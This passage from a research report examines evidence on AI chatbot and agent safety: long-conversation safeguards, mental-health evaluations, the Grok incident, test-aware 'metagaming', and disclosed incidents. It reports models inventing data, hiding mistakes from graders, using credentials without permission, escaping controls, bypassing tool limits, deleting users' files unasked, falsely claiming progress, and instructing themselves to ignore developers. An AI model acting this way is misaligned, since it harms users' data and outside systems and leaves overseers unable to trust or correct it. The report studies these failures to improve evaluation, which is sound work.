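| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Heavy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is around 560,000 people and 0.15% is around 1.2 million, though the groups overlap. OpenAI warns that signs this rare are hard to count, since even an accurate detector will flag many people who are well.

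The improvement was smaller in the clinicians' assessment than in the automated tests. In the automated psychosis tests, the rate of unintended answers fell from 73% with the August GPT-5 to 8% with the new model, a relative drop of about 89%. The clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, even though OpenAI considered GPT-4o worse than the August GPT-5. The two assessments used different conversations, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, but their figure is probably the safer guide to how much the answers improved.

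OpenAI built a new set of long-conversation tests from realistic scenarios chosen because the model was likely to fail them. It estimated that its latest models stayed "over 95%" reliable in these tests. That is higher than the 91% in the general suicide tests, presumably because the test material differed, since a long chat is unlikely to make a model safer. OpenAI did not give a long-conversation figure for the August version.

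### Independent tests of long conversations

Outside researchers have since run many tests of their own. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real transcripts from 18 people who had suffered delusions or other psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. The researchers had newer models write the next reply in 589 excerpts, typically about 20 messages long. Another model judged each reply for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion.

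To test the effect of length, researchers put more of the original conversation before the same stretch of messages. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of such a rise could come from a model copying bad replies in the added messages. After the researchers adjusted for this, every 100 extra messages still raised delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and romantic or similar replies by about 6, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. This is the best direct evidence that length itself weakens safeguards, because the user's latest messages stayed the same.

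Training still made a large difference. On the shorter stretches, GPT-4o gave delusional replies 50.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 15.6%, although both were continuing conversations that had already gone wrong. The older GPT-4 Turbo did better than GPT-4o, at 32.3%, so progress was uneven. Claude Opus 4.7 made romantic or similar replies about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The AI judge agreed with human labels only 78% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. OpenAI and Google partly funded the work.

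In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations with an AI model that played people with one of five vulnerabilities, such as mania or depression. Concerning behaviour increased from turn to turn, most steeply with simulated mania and psychosis. However, the AI model was instructed to provoke failures, so the increase may partly reflect growing pressure. Newer chatbot models generally behaved better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok.

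In the study's most useful experiment, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies were less concerning, scoring about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than in an unchanged copy, and the difference had not clearly faded after five turns. A bad reply therefore makes later ones slightly worse. A product could check replies before users see them, and the best time to correct a conversation is early.

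Longer conversations can also give a model more reason to be careful. Sterna's team sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user whose odd experiences developed into psychosis. Four trained psychology students judged when each model began to treat the situation as a possible mental health problem. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | First recognised a problem | Recognised it consistently from | Days it advised a break from chatbots |
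|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Day 24 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Never | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | Never | 0 |

Each model was tested in only one conversation, so the broad differences between models are more reliable than any exact day. Models that recognised the problem did not always respond well. The GPT-5.1 models offered plenty of comfort but never suggested that the user take a break from them, which matters when the chatbot has become part of the delusion. The researchers thought Haiku 4.5, by contrast, treated the user as ill too early, and a person with an ordinary worry might find that insulting or stop asking for help.

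*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that models also differed in when they advised a simulated user to seek help. Over 20 turns in the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o gave this advice most often around the fourth turn and then less and less. GPT-5 gave it about as often overall, but increasingly towards the end, as the user's state became clearer. This suggests that developers can influence whether a model becomes more or less careful as a conversation develops.

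In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots' replies to an imaginary user who believed that the world was a computer simulation. They compared replies at the start of the conversation, after 50 turns and after all 116. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk scores and the lowest safety scores.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations and found that declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer ones. The safeguards may have weakened as conversations went on, or these subjects may have kept people talking.

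### Memory

A product with memory stores facts or summaries from earlier chats and adds some of them to the model's context when a new chat begins, so the user no longer gets the protection of a fresh start. If a user spent last week persuading ChatGPT that they had made a great discovery, the model may receive a note saying so along with their next question. Researchers at OpenAI and Meta have both found that sycophancy increased in some cases when a model had such information about the user.

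There is little other evidence. Moore and colleagues tested models without memory, Weilnhammer and colleagues used the bare models that developers build on, and Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, so their results may understate the problem in real products. When Moore's team had GPT-4o answer the old conversations again, it gave fewer delusional replies than the transcripts contained (50.3% against 86.2%). Much of that gap was inevitable because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly, but they suggest that memory and system prompts in the original product may also have contributed.

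Memory can also preserve warning signs from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious risk. If someone hints at suicide in one chat and asks an apparently ordinary question about medicines in the next, ChatGPT can then answer more carefully. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests, so some contained errors. A false note could make ChatGPT cautious with someone who was never at risk.

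### Grok in July 2025

A few lines of instruction can undo trained behaviour faster than a long conversation can. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI said that an update late the previous evening had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) and Willison (2025) reproduce its explanation. Engineers ran experiments to find which lines were responsible, including tests that removed parts of the instructions, and settled on three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post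 and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engaging the user and matching the thread ahead of its core values, so it repeated whatever hatred the thread already contained.

Microsoft had described the same fault in Bing, which copied its users' tone with no reported instruction to do so. None of the three lines in Grok's prompt was an instruction to be racist. A model with robust training should be able to match a hostile tone without adopting hostile opinions, so the incident is evidence of weak training as well as a bad prompt.

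In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI had also added a public instruction to Grok's prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI did not include this instruction when it listed the lines responsible. The company did not publish its experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how much each instruction contributed.

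xAI suspended Grok's replies, removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new system prompt. Musk gave a less reassuring account. Maginative (2025) quotes a post in which he said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If so, the instructions brought out something that pretraining had put there and later training had not dealt with, as the thin-layer view would predict. One product from one company can't show that this is true of models in general, and Grok did unusually badly in later tests as well. In *DelusionEval*, Grok 4.20 helped with or encouraged harm in 11.6% of replies, the highest rate of any model tested, while several GPT-5.4 versions were at or near zero.

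### System prompts as a remedy

Companies also edit system prompts to fix faults quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's sycophancy and Codex's habit of mentioning goblins. This works best for a fault narrow enough to describe in a sentence. It doesn't change what the model has learned, so the fault can return when another company writes its own prompt or a later edit removes the instruction.

Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API, using a version that OpenAI describes as matching the one in ChatGPT. The API version showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour and referred users to outside help one-fortieth as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. Other layers of the product, such as system prompts and filters, may explain these differences, but only OpenAI could confirm this.

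Some remedies change how a product handles a conversation without retraining the model. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would send some sensitive chats to a reasoning model, because its reasoning models, trained with deliberative alignment, had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. Later evidence for this choice is mixed. More reasoning made no statistically clear difference to GPT-5.4's results in *DelusionEval*, and in Sterna's test GPT-5.1 Thinking took a week longer than GPT-5.1 Instant to identify the problem.

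By August 2025, ChatGPT reminded people to take breaks during long sessions. When OpenAI announced the change, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion. Its safety researchers had proposed such reminders months earlier, after their study with MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and that the idea went no further until reports of severe harm appeared. The delay was a product decision that better RLHF would not have prevented.

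### Whether longer training conversations solve the problem

Degradation in long chats is more plausibly a limit of RLHF, but it mostly looks like what Casper and colleagues call a tractable problem. RLHF doesn't require short conversations. The request $x$ can be 300 messages long, and the reward can depend on the whole conversation instead of one reply. Rewarding the whole conversation matters because each reply in a harmful conversation may look acceptable by itself.

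The main obstacle to training on long conversations is the time raters need to judge them. At 250 words a minute, a rater would need over two hours to read a conversation of 350 messages averaging 100 words, all for a single comparison. Developers can have AI models write and judge long conversations, as they already do for much other training, but the judges' mistakes then become part of the reward. Agents on long tasks pose the same problem on a larger scale.

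OpenAI's results show that training can help a good deal. Its May 2026 update, which changed both policies and training, improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the update's safety summaries, so the summaries apparently did not make everyday chats worse.

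OpenAI published no starting rates, but if the rate of safe responses rose by half, it was at most about 67% before the update, since it cannot exceed 100%. Seven months earlier, in October, OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. The two sets of tests probably measured different things. The October figures included long chats in which users asked outright for suicide or self-harm instructions, whereas the May tests covered risk that emerged gradually and changed the meaning of a later request.

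Other chatbots show the same weakness. In *TherapyProbe* (2026), three mental health chatbots passed tests in which a user stated a crisis directly, but all three failed when the user revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. The researchers then found the same failure in all six models they tried. Developers therefore need to train models on long conversations and also on conversations in which no single message would alarm anyone.

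## Do tests before release show how a product will behave in use?

A developer can test only the situations it has thought of or already seen. GPT-4o passed its tests in April 2025 because none of them measured sycophancy. Even a product that passes a much wider set of tests can misbehave in use, because real users bring cases that nobody tested and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. An agent's mistakes can also do lasting damage before anyone notices them.

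A model can pass every test and still have rare faults. If it passes all $n$ test cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. Passing 1,000 cases therefore can't rule out a fault that affects 3 conversations in 1,000. The formula also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of real use, which they seldom are. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a US think tank, points out that short benchmarks may miss behaviour that appears only when a model has tools, conflicting instructions or a long-term goal.

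Tools also make each failure more harmful. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but if an agent deletes a folder, it is gone before the user reads about it. An error rate that would be excellent for a chatbot that recommends films can therefore be too high for an agent. Suppose an agent wrongly destroys data in one task out of 10,000. A programmer who gives it 20 tasks a day, 250 days a year, has about a 39% chance of losing data within a year.

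### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, compares the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the earlier GPT-5.5. Another model read the reasoning both wrote during a set of alignment tests and found more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol. Metagaming was especially common on impossible programming tasks. OpenAI says researchers can treat such results like those from a test the model saw during training.

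A model's test scores can improve because it recognises more of the tests, even if its behaviour in use stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it takes to be real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 6.4%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, but the rate in use is still 10%.

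A monitor can count metagaming only when the model writes it down in its reasoning. OpenAI notes that this reasoning may not stay legible as training continues, so a falling rate may not mean that the model is metagaming less. This is one reason to want methods that don't depend on written reasoning, such as Højmark and colleagues' measurement of reward-seeking.

A model can also have good reason to mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.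 Although the systems' owners suffered actual intrusions, such tests may make a model look worse than it is, because it might have been more careful if it had known that the systems were real.

### OpenAI's audit of real conversations

Developers can avoid some of these problems by studying real use. In early 2026 OpenAI published an audit of ChatGPT conversations, described by Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*. It rests on the idea that people react when a model lets them down, even if they don't realise what went wrong. The audit had three steps:

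1. AI judges searched past conversations for users whose mood got worse.
2. For each one, the judges considered whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and quoted the evidence.
3. AI models grouped the diagnoses to find common faults.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. Nobody had told the judges which faults to look for. In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to keep working in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not do so. After the user had waited for hours and asked it to hurry, ChatGPT contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted that it could not do the job.

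Another user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and supplied code without checking or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported losing all their data. Nobody could have confidently identified the fault from the code alone, because it became clear only when the user explained what they had wanted. In a third case, which involved no serious error, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help instead of taking the obvious next step, until the user told it to stop.

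As a check, Sheahan compared the judges' findings across models. The judges found fewer untrue statements from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o but more problems with tone, which matches what users had said publicly. The results depend heavily on the judge's ability. On a test labeled by human experts, GPT-5 as a judge was better than o3 at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and o3 was better than o1. That test had a higher share of problem conversations than ordinary traffic does, so false alarms would probably make up more of the judges' findings in live use.

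The method is weakest at finding faults that users enjoy. A person whose chatbot praises a bad business plan may leave happy, so a search for worsening mood would miss much of the sycophancy that GPT-4o showed. It would also miss people who gave up without writing another message, and harm to third parties that the user didn't mind. The audit included only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

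The search could also miss most violations, even if conversations in which users' moods visibly worsened are twice as likely to contain one. If moods worsened in 10% of conversations, for example, those would account for only about 18% of all conversations with violations. The audit is a good way to discover new kinds of fault, but a developer that wants to know how common they are also has to check a random sample.

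Sheahan stresses that OpenAI does not treat users' mood as a target for training, which would bring back the problems of training on approval.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

An audit finds faults after users have encountered them, but OpenAI has also used real conversations before releasing a model to predict how it will behave. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader then labelled the new replies. OpenAI estimated, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 of the new model's replies would violate its harassment policy.

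Replaying requests from real users addresses two weaknesses of ordinary tests. Real requests include odd cases that no tester would invent. The model also has little reason to suspect a test, and OpenAI found almost no metagaming in these replays.

OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and comparing the results with what had happened. The estimates for misaligned behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. That is accurate enough to detect a fivefold increase in a fault, but too rough to confirm a small change. The forecast of about 30% fewer false claims of completed work should be more reliable than that error suggests, because OpenAI compared replays of both models, which cancels some of the error.

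The replays can't show how a conversation with the new model would have developed over 50 turns, because the older model wrote every earlier reply. They also leave out images, as well as users who opted out, and people may ask a more capable model to do things they never asked of the old one.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. OpenAI used another model to simulate the software tools' responses and tested the method on its employees' coding work. When a grader had to tell the original record from a replay, it chose the replay 42% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. The replays predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' actual use found an increase of similar size.

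### Files deleted by GPT-5.6 Sol

Within a week of the release, three developers wrote on X that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted things it should have left alone. 鹭羽 (2026) reports in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* that one of them, Bruno Lemos, had asked for a small set of test data to try out an application on a local machine. The model supplied the data and ran its tests, then started deleting data without being asked and wiped the live product's database. It could not restore a backup, but Lemos had made one by hand an hour earlier.

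Joey Kudish had a similar experience. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, Kudish said that the model finished the task correctly before it began a cleanup. *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026) reports that Kudish also had backups. During a coding task, the model deleted nearly every file on the Mac of Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI. 鹭羽 reports that these files could not be recovered.

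These were released products, and OpenAI confirmed that deletions had happened. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI as saying that the company had investigated "a handful of reports". Most commonly, the user had given Codex full access to the computer, without a sandbox (a sealed-off area that keeps an agent from doing damage outside it) or automatic review of its actions. The model then tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder, which Sottiaux called an honest mistake. This explanation fits Shumer's loss well, but it is a less obvious fit for the loss of a production database or for cleanups that nobody requested.

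OpenAI had seen related behaviour before the release. Its system card, which 李 says came out two weeks before the model, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, although the rates were low. In one internal case, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them, so it began to clear numbers 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It stopped when the user objected, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. OpenAI attributed such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to treat anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. It advised users to supervise the model, particularly on long tasks.

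Yet the model had done well on a test for accidental data loss, which measures whether a model can complete a task without overwriting the user's changes to files. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it when the score also counted finishing the task. For earlier models, OpenAI had added cautious instructions to the prompt to keep scores on this test high, but it trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. Nobody has shown that this change contributed to the deletions. However, a model can learn to protect a user's edits in a project without learning to protect everything else on the computer.

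Before release, the more realistic test, which replayed employees' work, correctly predicted an increase in unwanted actions, while the narrower test suggested little change. OpenAI judged the absolute rates low enough to release the model with a warning, so the release was partly a decision about acceptable risk and not simply a failure to detect a fault.

The problem also predates this model. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes GPT-5.4 deleting files from several project folders and the desktop in March, again with full access. A few posts are too little evidence to tell whether such deletions became more common with GPT-5.6. OpenAI called them rare, according to Jucan's *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* (2026).

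Some protection has to come after release. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews agents' reasoning and actions in live use and can stop a conversation when it detects a possible problem. Actions go ahead during the review, so an agent may have finished a deletion before the system reacts. OpenAI says the system can miss problems and tells developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

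### OpenAI's six disclosures

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models, along with rules for disclosing more. Associated Press' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behaviour and vows to track it* (2026) reports that OpenAI found all six during training or evaluation. They are therefore evidence of what its models can do, but not of how often customers encounter such behaviour. The table follows Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

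| Model or setting | Task or aim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased Astra-family model | Summarising its own work | It told itself to ignore developers' messages, in 27 summaries |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in training | Work with historical data and sources | It aimed to conceal mistakes, invent missing data and hide mismatches |
| A model looking for company earnings | Finding the figures | It sought credentials it had no permission to use, then made the figures up |
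| Models answering questions | Getting a citation or image-search results | They put data and an image on the public internet without asking, on two occasions |
| Models in separate training exercises | Completing the exercises | They exchanged requests and answers |
| Agents working together | Sharing a workbook | They put it on the public internet despite instructions to use only local files |

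Fried and Sabin do not report damage to any outsider from these six cases. In an earlier incident that did cause such damage, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their intended controls, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and accessed a limited amount of private data. OpenAI called this its most severe incident of the kind.

Several of the six cases involve a model hiding a fault from whoever would check its work. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs the security company Gray Swan AI, told the Associated Press that this makes sense if a model's objective is to get a good evaluation and it knows that it took a shortcut. Putting a file online to have something to cite also fits this grader explanation, since a grader that rewards citations may not check where they came from. But the cases don't establish the models' motives, and agents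 that share a workbook against instructions may just be trying to finish the task.

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI believed neither alignment nor monitoring was solved well enough for the industry to "responsibly scale at maximum speed". Chen blamed the incidents on a combination of models improving faster than OpenAI had expected and internal controls that the company could improve. Chen's comment about scaling concerns the pace of development and doesn't mean that OpenAI considers its current products unsafe. But it counts against the more confident form of the repair view, because OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to say that its methods are good enough.

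### Claude on real websites

Three weeks later, Anthropic made a similar disclosure in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers Claude's behaviour in tests and in work by the company's own staff, but not in use by customers. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had reached data that required a fee or an access token. It had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and bypassed limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

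Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact", and considers them much less severe than the four cybersecurity incidents. It briefed the White House and notified each agency. It gave few details about individual cases, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems, so outsiders can't judge how far each action went beyond the request.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects the public but makes the tests less like real use. A customer's agent will face websites that change, fail and require confirmation in ways that a simulated web may not reproduce. A capable model may also recognise a simulated test more easily than a live one. Developers therefore need very good simulations or a few closely supervised live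 tests.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

The best recent evidence that testing works is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

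Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that people expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in doing tasks without human help. OpenAI cancelled it because of test results, whereas in April 2025 it had launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. It had also released GPT-5.6 Sol after finding a milder form of one of the same faults. In an August statement quoted by thezvi, OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The cancellation suggests that this requirement has some effect on what OpenAI releases.

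The decision to cancel a release is weaker evidence that the models which pass testing are safe. Tests that catch an obviously deceptive model may still miss one that deceives rarely, or only when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. Nobody can check the decision against real use, because customers never use the cancelled model. Cancelling a release also doesn't remove the risk inside the company, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosed incidents took place. Jain said OpenAI wants development inside the company to be safe too.

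### Why incident counts can't show a trend

Reports of AI incidents multiplied in 2026, but that alone doesn't show that models are getting worse. The number of incidents that reach the public depends on three things:

$$\text{reported incidents} = N \times p \times s$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks people give AI models, $p$ is the chance that a task leads to an incident, and $s$ is the share of incidents that somebody reports. Suppose that in one year the number of tasks grows tenfold, the chance of an incident per task halves, and the share reported doubles. Reported incidents then rise tenfold even though the models have become safer. Reported incidents could also fall while models become less safe.

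The share of incidents that is reported can change a great deal. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents wrote to outside websites. OpenAI had not disclosed this, and it became public only after researchers found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. Under its new rules, OpenAI will publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. If the rules work, the number of incidents it reports will rise.

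A report's date can also mislead readers about when incidents happened. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents the six cases as behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, 11 months before the announcement. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would put all six in September.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The 17,000 wiki posts were one episode, and the 27 altered summaries made up one of OpenAI's six reports. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, an entry in a public incident monitor, combines several developers' losses in an AI-written summary of news coverage. The entry does not give the number of people using the model. Such monitors help show what can go wrong, but they are unlikely to include losses that no journalist hears of.

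An incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found its first three cybersecurity incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one per 47,000. After finding a fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. Four incidents in 481 million is one per 120 million, about 2,500 times lower, but most of the added transcripts came from situations where such an incident was much less likely or impossible. The wider search is good evidence that Anthropic did not overlook many similar cases. The rate from the first scan is closer to the risk in cybersecurity tests where Claude can reach the internet, although that scan missed some relevant transcripts.

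The best denominator for a released agent's rate of harm would be the number of tasks in which it could have done that harm. For example, a developer could publish, for each model, how many tasks ran with permission to delete files and how many of those led to a deletion the user had not authorised. The developer would need to separate full access from sandboxed use, since a safer default setting could reduce losses without any change in the model. It would also need to define a serious incident the same way across models. In its system card, OpenAI warns that the severity levels are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

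The developer should look for incidents in a random sample of tasks rather than wait for complaints. AI judges could review the sample, and people could check some of the tasks the judges flagged and some they passed, to estimate how often the judges raise false alarms and how often they miss incidents. The sample would have to be large. If unauthorised deletions happened in 10 of every 100,000 tasks with one model and 5 with the next, a developer would need to examine about 470,000 tasks from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Anthropic has already used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts in a single investigation, so cost is no longer a good reason not to measure the rate.
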